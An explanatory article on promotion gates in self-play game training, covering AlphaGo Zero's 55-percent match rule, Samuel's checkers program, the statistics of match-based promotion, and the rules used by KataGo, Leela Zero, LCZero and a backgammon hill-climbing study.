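# Gating new checkpoints against the current best in self-play training

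## What is a gate in self-play training?

In self-play training, a game-playing program learns from games in which it, or versions of it, plays every side. Some self-play systems add a gate, a rule that a newly trained version replaces the version generating those games only if it beats that version by a set margin. The best-known gate is the one used in AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind published in October 2017. A new version of AlphaGo Zero had to win more than 55 percent of a 400-game match against the current one.

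Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves from rewards (here, wins and losses) rather than from examples of correct behaviour. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) characterises it by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself, and counts Go, chess, poker and video games among its successes. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural tree search outside games, notes that some authors use the term more loosely, for keeping track of the best policy so far by comparing each new one with it, even though nothing learns from the two playing each other. That practice is a gate without self-play. Self-play without a gate is also common. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual routine as one agent periodically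 freezing while the other adapts to it, after which they swap roles on a schedule, regardless of who wins.

### The player: a network plus a search

The part of AlphaGo Zero that learns is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A saved copy of those parameters at one point in training is a checkpoint. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on the program, write the network as

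(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position on the board with its recent history and θ stands for the parameters. The first output, p, gives a probability to each of the 361 points where a stone can go and to passing. The second, v, is a single number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move.

A network of this kind can play on its own, by choosing whatever move has the highest probability. It plays far better with a tree search on top (Monte Carlo tree search, in full). The search runs a number of simulations from the current position, 1,600 per move during training. Each simulation walks down a tree of possible continuations, and at every step it picks the move a with the highest sum Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average value that earlier simulations found below that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried:

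U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + visits to a)

Here P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search passes the value back up the path, updating every average. After the last simulation, the search converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than p, because a move that the network first rated highly loses visits if the search finds that it leads to bad positions.

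Training exploits the difference. For every position of a finished game the system stores the position, the search's probabilities π and the result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). It keeps these records in a replay buffer, a store of recent self-play games, and draws training positions from it at random. The optimiser then adjusts the parameters to make this loss small:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

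The first term pulls v towards the actual result, the second pulls p towards the move probabilities from the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large. (This c is a different constant from the one in the search.) So the network learns to approximate in a single evaluation what the search took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from that better first guess. The company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), describes each iteration as making the system a little stronger and its games a little better. It does not mention the gate, which checks whether each new checkpoint is an improvement.

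### Elo ratings

Researchers usually report the strength of such programs in Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the standard formula for the predicted chance that A beats B, which one can write as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

With equal ratings the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. A lead of 35 points gives 55 percent, and a lead of 200 points gives about 76 percent. Run backwards, the formula turns a win rate w into a lead of 400 · log₁₀(w / (1 − w)) points, so AlphaGo Zero's threshold of 55 percent asks for an observed lead of about 35 points. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten. Taken literally, that version gives only 62 percent for 200 points, while the same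 paper equates 200 points with 75 percent, so the base must be ten.)

The scale also shows how much of the playing strength comes from the search. In a tournament at five seconds a move, Silver and colleagues rated the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and its raw network, playing without any look-ahead, at 3,055. The formula predicts that the raw network, 2,130 points behind, would win about one game in 210,000. Nobody could check that figure by playing, and it assumes that results combine consistently across players of very different strength. To anchor the scale, Silver and colleagues included the results of earlier AlphaGo versions against two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because the ratings would otherwise come out "unrealistically high".

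### AlphaGo Zero's three processes

Three processes ran side by side while AlphaGo Zero trained, none waiting for the others to finish.

The optimiser trained the network on 64 GPUs. Each training step updated the parameters once, using 2,048 positions drawn uniformly from the most recent 500,000 self-play games. The optimiser saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

The evaluator played each new checkpoint, called the candidate, against the current best, which was generating the self-play games at the time. Each match lasted 400 games, and both sides ran 1,600 simulations per move and always chose the move with the most visits. If the candidate won more than 55 percent of the games (at least 221), it replaced the current best. This replacement, called a promotion, also made it the opponent that the next candidate had to beat.

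In self-play, the current best played 25,000 games against itself per iteration, again using 1,600 simulations a move (about 0.4 seconds). These games were meant to be varied as well as strong, so the program chose each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to visit counts. It also added noise to the search's starting probabilities, which gave every legal move some chance of being tried.

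In outline:

```
net    <- network with random parameters
best   <- copy of net
buffer <- empty store for the latest 500,000 games

SELF-PLAY, repeat:
    best plays 25,000 games against itself, 1,600 simulations a move
    add the games to buffer, dropping the oldest

OPTIMISER, repeat:
    draw 2,048 positions from buffer
    adjust net towards the search probabilities and the results
    every 1,000 steps: hand a copy of net to the evaluator

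EVALUATOR, for each candidate:
    play 400 games, candidate against best, 1,600 simulations a move
    if candidate wins more than 220: best <- candidate
```

The paper's first full run lasted about three days, with 700,000 training steps and 4.9 million self-play games. That makes 700 checkpoints, or three to four candidates for every 25,000 games. If the evaluator gave each candidate a full match, it played 280,000 games, a little under 6 percent on top of the self-play games, so the gate took a small share of the computing.

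Silver and colleagues tested each checkpoint before letting it generate data "to ensure we always generate the best quality data", and they set the bar at a 55 percent win rate rather than a bare majority "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Two equally strong players will rarely split 400 games exactly, so a 50 percent bar would promote a candidate no stronger than the current best about half the time. A 55 percent bar makes such promotions rarer, but it also rejects candidates that are only slightly better.

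The first purpose assumes that a player that wins matches also produces better training data. This is plausible because a stronger player's searches give the network better targets, and the results of its games more accurately reflect which side stood better. But the match does not measure the quality of the training data directly. The players are at their most deterministic in the match, while the games that fill the buffer include deliberate noise and random choices. The paper also did not report a training run without the gate for comparison, so its results cannot show how much the gate contributed. Within two months, the same group described a system without a gate in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). That system used the latest parameters to generate games and omitted the evaluation step.

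In AlphaGo Zero, the gate decided only which network generated the self-play data. As the outline shows, the evaluator could update `best` but did not change the network in training. When a candidate failed its match, the optimiser kept training from that point instead of going back to the last version that had passed. The next candidate was therefore the failed one with 1,000 more steps of training.

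Rejecting a checkpoint therefore did little harm, and small gains could add up over several rejections. Suppose one checkpoint is 20 Elo points stronger than the current best. Its expected score is 53 percent, so it will probably fail. If the following checkpoints add another 20 points, the expected score rises to nearly 56 percent and a promotion becomes more likely than not. Because each candidate played the current best rather than the checkpoint just before it, a gain of 35 points did not have to come from a single checkpoint.

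A promotion changed the training data slowly. The buffer held 20 iterations' worth of games, so after a new current best had played its first 25,000 games, 95% of the data still came from earlier play. If many candidates in a row failed, one player's games would gradually fill the buffer, and the optimiser would keep fitting the network to that player's searches until a candidate beat that player.

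Here, "best" means only that a candidate beat the previous best player. The evaluator did not test it against the best players before that one, and no human or outside program took part in the decision. Silver and colleagues ran outside tests separately from the gate, including a match that AlphaGo Zero won by 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

### Samuel's Alpha and Beta

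Gates are much older than neural networks that play Go. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Arthur Samuel, 1959) describes a checkers program for the IBM 704 that learned partly by playing itself. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial, a weighted sum of features such as mobility or control of the centre. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, plus a fixed term for the advantage in pieces. It learned by changing the weights and swapping out features that seemed useless.

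Samuel first tried to have the program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its polynomial after every move by comparing its earlier score for a position with the score that look-ahead produced one move later. Beta kept the same polynomial throughout each game. When a game ended, a neutral part of the program determined the result. If Alpha had won, or was ahead when the game was cut off, Beta received Alpha's current scoring system. If Beta had won or was ahead, Alpha received a black mark.

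After an arbitrary number of black marks, usually three, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero, on the assumption that Alpha was on the wrong track. Samuel called this change drastic but thought it was sometimes necessary. He saw learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks, and a learner that changes its weights a little at a time can get stuck on one of them. The large change was meant to move Alpha off such a peak. If that failed, the experimenter could restore an earlier state by hand.

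Samuel's gate changed the learner after a lost game, whereas AlphaGo Zero's gate did not affect the optimiser when a candidate failed. The training data also differed, since Alpha learned from its games against Beta, while AlphaGo Zero's network learned from games the current best played against itself.

The first test series ran to 28 games, of which Alpha won 16 and lost 12. The order of the results is more telling than the total:

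| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Samuel's account of the play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | steadily better, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | tricky but beatable, according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | approaching a better-than-average player |

Alpha had its worst record against Beta in the games where the program played its best checkers. Beta had inherited Alpha's improvements along the way, so it was a harder opponent by then. Samuel expected Alpha to find it harder to improve as learning went on and to win less often, perhaps less than half the time near a peak. With seven games per row, chance could also account for a good part of the pattern. Alpha's score against its previous version did not follow how well it played. To judge quality of play, Samuel pitted Alpha against human players, or had it go through published games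 and measured how often it agreed with the masters' moves.

Samuel found the learning in this first series erratic, and one of his remedies was a stricter gate. A single win could be a fluke. Alpha might also build an early advantage, let its polynomial degenerate, and still win, so that Beta would adopt the damaged version. For the second series, Samuel therefore required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta would adopt its polynomial, though he stated the rule without giving a number of games. AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent threshold served the same purpose. Over the first 28 games of the new series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel took the drop in losses as a sign of stability but warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. He had changed several other things, Beta now adopted new polynomials less often by design, and a programming error had disabled adoption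 for part of the tests.

Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel judged that this procedure had learned fairly fast but soon approached a plateau because its human-made list of features was not good enough. More wins by Alpha over Beta could not have revealed that limit, since both players used the same list. Games against people gave a clearer measure of the program's strength. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games by mail against the program and drew one hurried game with it over the board.

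## What does winning 55 percent of 400 games prove?

A match is a sample. Against a given opponent, under fixed conditions, a candidate has some true win rate p, the share of games it would win if the match never ended. The evaluator sees only 400 of those games. If each game is an independent trial with chance p of a win, the number of wins averages 400p, and its standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is

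√(400 · p · (1 − p))

For two equal players, the standard error of the win rate measured over 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, or 10 wins. AlphaGo Zero's threshold of 55 percent is therefore two standard errors above an even score.

To get the chance of promotion, one can approximate the distribution of wins by a normal curve and take the part beyond 220.5, halfway between the last failing score and the first passing one. For an equal candidate, 220.5 lies (220.5 − 200) / 10 = 2.05 standard deviations above the average, and 2 percent of the curve lies beyond that point. The same steps give the other rows:

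| True win rate | True lead in Elo points | Chance of promotion | Average match score of those promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | −14 | 0.2% | 55.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.0% | 56.0% |
| 52% | 14 | 10.5% | 56.3% |
| 55% | 35 | 48% | 57.1% |
| 60% | 70 | 98% | 60.1% |

The gate rarely promotes a candidate by mistake, but it often rejects one that is stronger than the current best. It rejects nine in ten candidates that are 14 Elo points stronger. About one in five such candidates loses its match, with fewer than 200 wins. In *LZ's progression*, a 2018 forum discussion of the open-source program Leela Zero, a Go player posting as ez4u pointed out that many candidates scoring below 50 percent over 400 games would score above 50 percent over 10,000.

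A single pass is therefore decent evidence that the candidate is stronger, but it gives a poor estimate of the margin. With the lowest passing score, 221 wins, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true win rate is about 50.4 to 60.1 percent, or a lead of 3 to 71 Elo points.

Longer matches would help, but the number of games needed rises steeply as the difference in strength shrinks. A match of fixed length needs about 1,080 games to tell a 55 percent candidate from an equal one with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, and about 6,800 games for a 52 percent candidate. AlphaGo Zero produced three to four candidates per 25,000 self-play games, so 6,800-game matches would have taken nearly as many games as the self-play itself.

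Training soon produces another candidate after a rejection, though. If seven candidates in a row each have a true win rate of 52 percent, the chance that at least one passes is more than 50 percent.

### Lucky winners

The 2 percent figure applies to one match. AlphaGo Zero's first full run had 700 checkpoints, and if all of them had been exactly as strong as the first player, about 14 would still have passed.

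In the same discussion as ez4u, a poster called moha gave an extreme example, in which a bug makes a program play random moves whatever network it loads. A few percent of the matches would still cross the threshold by luck, and the rating graph would climb, although the latest network would be no stronger than the first. By the figures in the table, each lucky promotion would add about 42 points to a graph built from match scores, so 14 of them would add nearly 600. Another poster expected the climb to be almost too slow to see. Moha answered that it would be a straight line, because the chance of a lucky pass never falls, whereas further gains get harder for a program that is really learning. A rating graph that rises in a straight line may therefore be a sign of lucky promotions rather than learning.

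Real candidates vary in strength, and among them the same effect takes a milder form, usually called selection bias. The gate picks candidates by match score, which depends on both strength and luck, so those that pass have mostly had good luck. The last column of the table shows that candidates with a true win rate of 52 percent score 56.3 percent on average when they pass.

Moha guessed that most networks promoted at 55 percent had a true win rate of around 52 percent. Whether that is right depends on how strong the optimiser's candidates are. Suppose that of 1,000 candidates, 500 equal the current best, 400 have a true win rate of 52 percent and 100 have one of 55 percent. About 100 will pass, with 10 from the first group, 42 from the second and 48 from the third. Their match scores will average nearly 57 percent, and their true win rates about 53 percent. For this mixture, the guess looks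 a little too low, though it is right that true win rates are lower than match scores. With fewer strong candidates, it would be close.

A lower threshold makes the illusion of progress worse. In *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, a discussion among the developers of the chess program LCZero, Michel van den Bergh replied to Linscott (2018) by asking readers to imagine that every network has the same strength. Half of all matches would then show a gain, and a project that accepted only the winners would seem to improve steadily even though its networks were getting no stronger. He also objected to using the same matches to choose networks and to measure their progress, which he called an unavoidable source of bias.

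A fresh match after the promotion removes that bias, because its luck is independent of the luck that helped the candidate pass. The score should drop on average, but it can rise in any single case. In *LZ's progression*, a later part of the Leela Zero discussion, forum users exchanging results with Vargo recorded such a rise in August 2019. The project's 240th network had passed its gate against the 230th by 225 games to 176 (56.1 percent). In a new match of 400 games, it won 233 (58.3 percent).

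### Other promotion rules

The strong Go program KataGo uses a much lower threshold, in a gate that Wu (2020) describes as fairly lightweight in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. A candidate replaces the current best if it wins at least 100 of 200 games. Because a tie counts as a pass, an equally strong candidate passes about 53 percent of the time, and one with a true win rate of 52 percent passes about 74 percent of the time. Promotion in KataGo is therefore hardly evidence of progress. The gate usually rejects a clearly weaker candidate, though, since one with a true win rate of 45 percent fails about nine times in ten.

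Leela Zero, which volunteers trained on their own computers after the model of AlphaGo Zero, went at the problem differently and let the length of the match depend on the results. Its tool is the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT. The test compares two hypotheses about the candidate, and the FAQ of Leela Zero gives the one that matters for promotion, a win rate of 55 percent, or 35 Elo points. Take as the other that the candidate is exactly equal. After each game the test asks how much more probable the results so far are under the first hypothesis than under the second, and takes the logarithm of that ratio:

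LLR = wins · ln(0.55 / 0.50) + losses · ln(0.45 / 0.50)

Each win adds 0.095 and each loss takes away 0.105. The match goes on until the sum leaves a fixed corridor, whose edges Leela Zero's *SPRT.cpp* computes as

upper bound = ln((1 − β) / α), lower bound = ln(β / (1 − α))

Here α is the tolerated risk of promoting an equal candidate, and β is the tolerated risk of rejecting one that is 35 points stronger. Leela Zero's *Validation.cpp*, the program that runs test matches on a user's own machine, sets both to 0.05 and has the two networks swap colours after every game. With those values, the bounds are ±ln 19, or ±2.94. The candidate passes above the upper bound and fails below the lower one.

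The test saves time by stopping as soon as the results are clear enough. It can end after 31 straight wins or 28 straight losses, and it rejects a bad candidate with a true win rate of 40 percent after about 120 games on average. If either hypothesis is exactly true, it needs about 530 games, roughly half as many as a fixed-length match with the same error rates. It takes longest when the true win rate lies between the two hypotheses, with about 860 games needed for a candidate at 52.5 percent.

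The number of games has no upper limit either. The forum post *SPRT questions* shows a test of the chess program Stockfish that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with its ratio at 0.72, between the same bounds of ±2.94. The test was meant to detect a gain of a few points at most, and most of its games were draws.

Passing the test also doesn't measure how much the new checkpoint has improved. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess engine programmers, explains that the test only indicates which of the two hypotheses is closer to the true difference. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the hypotheses chosen. In one test posted in the discussion with Vargo, a user set them at 0 and 1 Elo points. The match ended 222 to 178, but the ratio had moved only 0.13 from zero because 400 games provide almost no evidence about a difference of one point.

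Leela Zero seems to have ended undecided matches at about 400 games. Its public match list counted games against that length, and candidates still between the two bounds at that point appear to have needed only a 55 percent score to pass. One candidate failed at 212 to 188. The 240th network was promoted after winning 225 to 176, which gives a ratio of 2.90, just short of the upper bound.

The same list once showed a single pairing twice with the same time stamp, as a pass at 390 to 318 (55.1 percent) and as a fail at 498 to 425 (54.0 percent). One poster attributed this to a server error, since fixed. The numbers are consistent with a match whose last results arrived late, in which case the extra 215 games split 108 to 107. The sequential test's ratio was 3.67 after 708 games, above the upper bound, and 2.69 after 923, back between the bounds. The verdict changed because of a 1.1-point drop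 in the score, which is well within the noise. Even the failing score is 2.4 standard errors above 50 percent, so the candidate was very probably stronger than its opponent, by a margin close to the one required to pass.

West, Maire and colleagues (2019) used another rule in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, which studied whether a program learns faster if it starts with the ends of games. For one experiment, on the chess variant Racing Kings, they added a gate modelled on AlphaGo Zero's. The gate computes a 95 percent Wilson interval, a range of plausible true win rates that stays reliable even in short matches. If the whole interval lies above 50 percent, the candidate takes over, and if it all lies below, the current best stays. The match also ends without a promotion once the interval is less than 10 percentage points wide, which takes about 400 games in an even match.

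Over 400 games the rule requires 221 wins, the same number AlphaGo Zero required. But the rule can pass a candidate before the last game, which gives a weak candidate more chances to pass by luck. Winning the first six games is enough, and a candidate only as strong as the current best does that one time in 64. If the program recomputes the interval after every game, 4.5 percent of these equal candidates have passed by game 18, and the share keeps growing for several hundred more games.

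West and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping method does not give exactly 95 percent confidence, but they consider it precise enough for choosing which network generates training games. Chess engine programmers know well that checking a match repeatedly and stopping once one side looks better increases false positives. Laskos, in *Type I error in LOS based early stopping rule*, used a threshold of 99.9 percent confidence at each check to keep false positives under 5 percent over matches of 50 to 50,000 games. The sequential test avoids this problem because its bounds account for a check after every game.

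| Rule | Candidate takes over if | Length of match | Chance that an equal candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | it wins at least 221 games | 400 games | 2% |
| KataGo | it wins at least 100 games | 200 games | 53% |
| Sequential test, 0 against 35 points | the ratio exceeds 2.94 | open, about 530 games on average if the players are equal | about 5% |
| Wilson interval | the whole interval lies above 50% | up to about 400 games | 4.5% by game 18, more by the end |

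### When the games resemble one another

All these figures assume independent games, but games between two programs can be far from independent. In AlphaGo Zero's matches, both sides always played the move with the most visits. Two fully deterministic players alternating colours over 400 games would play only two different games, 200 times each. AlphaGo Zero was not fully deterministic, because its search looked at positions in randomly chosen rotations and reflections, which can change which move it chooses when two are close. It is unclear how much its match games differed.

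Partial repetition also weakens the evidence. Suppose the 400 games are split evenly among 20 openings, and results within an opening have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of games by 1 + 19 · 0.2 = 4.8, so the 400 games provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. The standard error of the win rate rises from 2.5 percentage points to 5.5. A candidate equal in strength to the current best would then pass AlphaGo Zero's gate about one time in six, instead of one in fifty.

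LCZero's matches in early 2018 had this fault. Linscott said that they usually covered a single opening and were not representative, and that the developers were working on more variety. Van den Bergh concluded that such a match measures the change in strength only in those few openings. He thought this was acceptable for a gate, at least in a project whose program is meant to learn everything from its own play. To measure strength, he wanted games to start from a prepared set of openings.

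KataGo keeps some variety in its gating games. Wu turned off the search noise but kept the rules and board size random, and the program still picks its moves somewhat randomly, though less so than in self-play. This variety makes each game a slightly weaker measure of skill, but it makes the results of 200 games closer to independent.

### A backgammon champion and its lucky challengers

Backgammon has the opposite difficulty, because the dice make every game different but also let weak players beat strong ones. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, built a learner that was little more than a gate. They wanted to know why TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's program of the early 1990s, had become so good through self-play, and suspected that the game itself had contributed more to its success than the learning method.

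Their champion was a small neural network with 3,980 weights, all zero at the start. In each generation they made a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights and let the two play a few games. If the challenger won more than half, it became the champion. The network did not learn in any other way, either through search or by adjustment towards the results of its games.

The networks improved quickly, then declined to mediocre play. Pollack and Blair blamed the short matches. Telling two close backgammon players apart can take hundreds of games, so a well-tested champion could lose its place to a "lucky novice". They named this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months in 1990. Samuel's remedy was a longer match, but Pollack and Blair thought that would take too much computation, so they changed two other things.

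First, they played the games in pairs, with the same dice rolls for both and the order of play reversed. Two identical networks would then always win one game each. The second change concerned the promotion itself. A winning challenger no longer replaced the champion but only pulled it a short way in its own direction:

champion := 0.95 · champion + 0.05 · challenger

A lucky challenger now did little harm, because the new champion still made most of its moves as before. Harmful changes that slip through by luck also point in random directions and partly cancel over many generations, while changes that help tend to add up. Because the rule spreads the decision over many small matches, no single match has to be reliable.

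At first a challenger had to win three games out of four. This was a very loose gate, since an equal player would pass it 31 percent of the time with independent dice (the paired dice lower the figure somewhat). After about 20,000 generations, the champion's results began to get worse against Pubeval, a moderately good public program used as an outside benchmark, while challengers were replacing the champion more often. The increase surprised Pollack and Blair, who had expected a better champion to be harder to beat. Their explanation was that a small change to a good network usually produces another network that plays almost the same moves, so many challengers were about as good as the champion, and a few games could not show which was better.

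Pollack and Blair therefore tightened the gate to five wins out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. If games are independent, a challenger equal to the current best passes the first of these gates 11 percent of the time and the second 3.5 percent. Only one of ten new runs on the same schedule produced a competitive player, because in the other nine the gate tightened before enough challengers were succeeding. When they tightened it only after the challengers' success rate exceeded 15 percent over 1,000 generations, all ten runs worked.

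After 100,000 generations the first champion won 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, up from none at the start, and the best player evolved reached about 45 percent. It also did better and better against frozen copies of itself from generations 1,000 and 10,000, so the gains were real. In a further experiment, training against the current champion worked better than training against any of three fixed opponents of different strength, apparently because it kept the chance of winning near one half, where each result carries the most information.

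Pollack and Blair considered their player about as good as Tesauro's 1992 network, and concluded that Tesauro's learning method had not been essential. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, disagreed, and settled the comparison by testing his old networks against Pubeval. The network the same size as Pollack and Blair's won nearly 56 percent of 10,000 games. He estimated that the gap between the two players was 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

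Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and got no further than 41 percent. When progress stopped, the weights in his copy were still so small that the network could do little more than add up the features of a position one by one. He suspected that random changes, selected by short matches, never found the combinations of features that his own method had learned.

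## Why did AlphaZero drop the gate, and what happened in projects that kept it?

The gate was the whole learning method in Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment, but in AlphaGo Zero DeepMind added it to a method that already learned from search, and soon dropped it. AlphaZero, the successor program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, has a single network that the optimiser updates continually. The latest parameters play both sides of every self-play game. AlphaZero keeps no current best, so a checkpoint does not have to win a match before it generates games.

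The 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues briefly describes dropping the gate as one of several differences from AlphaGo Zero. Its only hint of a reason is that AlphaZero does not wait for an iteration to complete, and it reports no experiment on the gate. The 2018 version in *Science* also had no gate. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes an open-source reimplementation for the game of Go, sets out the details of both programs and lists AlphaZero's evaluation criterion as "none".

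AlphaZero dropped the gate without replacing it. It has no league, the population of current and frozen opponents that DeepMind later used for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. A league addresses strategies that beat one another in a cycle, a problem that Silver and colleagues do not mention in the preprint. They still played matches between checkpoints, at one second per move, but only to plot rating curves.

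AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against its gated predecessor, the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This is weak evidence about the gate, because much else had also changed. AlphaZero had played 21 million training games to AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, with half as many simulations per move, and each of its 700,000 training steps used twice as many positions. In the AlphaZero preprint, AlphaZero took eight hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, which AlphaGo Zero had beaten 100 to 0. Tian and colleagues instead give eight hours as the time AlphaZero took to reach the level of three-day AlphaGo Zero.

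### What a gate costs

The match games take little computing. In AlphaGo Zero they added about 6 percent to self-play. If AlphaZero had tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in the same way, its 700 matches would have added 280,000 games, or 1.3 percent of its self-play games in Go and 0.6 percent in chess. In the 2019 run that Wu describes, KataGo used up to 28 GPUs, two of them for gating. The next run, which ended in June 2020, used two out of about 46, according to the project's repository. The largest share was in ELF OpenGo, whose first, gated version had 100 GPUs for evaluation and 300 to 2,000 for self-play, according to Tian's slides, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*.

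Chess would also have required a different rule, because so many games end in a draw. AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, so it would have failed a gate that required wins in more than 55 percent of games. Counting each draw as half a point gives it 64 percent. A chess gate can easily count draws that way, but DeepMind wanted one algorithm with the same settings for three games, and a threshold that suits Go may not suit chess. Silver and colleagues do not discuss this, so we can only guess whether it influenced them.

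The gate's greater drawback is probably delay, because the old network goes on producing the training data while a stronger one is held back. Leela Zero kept a 55 percent gate, and a list in the forum discussion with ez4u shows ten promotions between 22 April and 9 May 2018, or about one every two days. Each winner scored between 54 and 59 percent. A 400-game match rejects about nine in ten candidates that are only 14 Elo points stronger, so some of the networks that failed between promotions were probably better than the one generating the games.

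AlphaGo Zero's buffer changed so slowly that a single wrong rejection made little difference to the training data, but a long series of them could slow learning more.

### ELF OpenGo's 100 to 0

Tian and colleagues compared the two designs by training two small networks from scratch for 12 hours, one in a gated mode modelled on AlphaGo Zero and the other in an ungated mode modelled on AlphaZero. Each network had 5 blocks of layers, compared with 20 in their main network. The ungated network beat the gated one by 100 games to 0.

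Taken at face value, that is an enormous difference. If the games were independent, the true win rate was above 97 percent with 95 percent confidence, which corresponds to a lead of more than 600 Elo points. But the two modes differed in much more than the gate. The gated mode worked as follows:

1. When a new network becomes the current best, every self-play machine abandons its unfinished games, loads that network and starts again.
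2. The machines play until the server has collected a set number of games. Training waits for them.
3. The server trains for 1,000 steps and sends the candidate to the evaluation machines.
4. If the candidate reaches 55 percent, the cycle starts over. If it fails, the server collects a further batch of games by the old network and trains for another 1,000 steps.

In the ungated mode, no part of the system waits for another. A self-play machine switches to each new network as it arrives, even mid-game. With the large network, a game took about an hour and a new network appeared every 10 to 15 minutes, so four to six networks might each play part of the same game. In the gated mode, each promotion could discard up to an hour of play from every unfinished game.

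On the team's hardware, the ungated mode produced more than five times as many self-play games in the same time, and about 1.5 times as many games per training step. If both figures held for the small networks, the ungated one had more than five times the games and more than three times the training steps after 12 hours. Tian and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the higher throughput that comes from not waiting.

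Having fewer self-play games per training step may also have hurt the gated run. The main, ungated run had about 13 games per step, and Tian and colleagues found that training suffered when the ratio fell well below ten, probably because the network overfitted (it memorised the games in the buffer instead of learning what carries over to new ones). Dividing 13 by 1.5 gives a little under nine for the gated mode, which is close to the level where training began to suffer.

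Early in a run, a few times more training could account for 600 points. In KataGo's repository, the ratings for the run that began in December 2019 rise from −1,184 after three quarters of a day to −280 a day later. Part of that 900-point gain came from a switch to a larger network, but it shows how steeply ratings rise at the start, and the two ELF OpenGo networks had trained for only half a day.

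A gate does not require this waiting, since AlphaGo Zero's three processes ran in parallel. A fair test would compare that arrangement with an ungated one at the same number of games and training steps, but Tian and colleagues did not run that test. Their result is good evidence against stopping a large system for every match, but it does not show whether gating itself helps or harms.

In their gated version, many machines played at once, and short games finished first. If the server requests 1,000 games and computes the win rate from the first 400 to finish, the candidate's score depends too much on how it does in short games. Tian and colleagues warn that this harms training, and their server had to correct for it, as well as for machines that failed or took too long.

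### Leela Chess Zero lowers the bar

Leela Chess Zero (LCZero) changed its rule during training. Its networks had needed a score above 55 percent, according to a participant in a thread that Linscott started on 29 March 2018. From that day, the project accepted candidates that measured up to 50 Elo points weaker than the previous network, which corresponds to a score of about 43 percent. Linscott described the new rule as basically always promoting, with some protection against large regressions, and admitted that it was not statistically sound.

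Within hours a network passed with a result of −18 points, and a user asked why the project did not keep the stronger one. The contributor jkiliani replied that 18 points was within the noise, so nobody knew whether the new network was weaker. jkiliani also argued that learning benefits when the network plays out the moves it has just learned as soon as possible, because this direct feedback helps it escape a local optimum (a state that no small change improves, although much better ones exist). A network with a bug would still fail the gate.

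He also explained why Leela Zero could use a stricter gate. That project took several checkpoints from each round of training, and the gate discarded the overfitted ones. LCZero lowered its learning rate, the size of the optimiser's adjustments, during each round and produced one network at the end. This usually brought faster improvement but sometimes produced an overfitted network, and jkiliani suspected that network 58 was one. Because LCZero had only one candidate per round, each rejection by a strict gate would have kept the old network in place for another round.

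A user posting as GK pointed out that the new rule let small losses accumulate. Three networks had just passed with losses of 46, 28 and 18 points, a total of 92, yet the project would reject a single loss of 56. Adding the losses ignores the noise in each measurement, but the objection holds even if every measurement is exact. Each candidate faced only the latest accepted network, so ten successive losses of 40 points would all pass. A project can prevent this by also testing each candidate against the strongest earlier network. A strict gate like AlphaGo Zero's is less prone to this problem because a weaker candidate rarely replaces the current best.

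The argument about local optima is harder to judge. Another participant, kostuek, compared the network to a climber who can see only a short distance and must sometimes go downhill to reach a higher peak. This describes a gate that undoes the learner's changes after a failure. Pollack and Blair's gate worked this way, since their champion stayed the same when a challenger lost. AlphaGo Zero's optimiser, however, kept updating the network after a failed match, so its gate could trap the network only indirectly, by training it for too long to imitate one player's searches.

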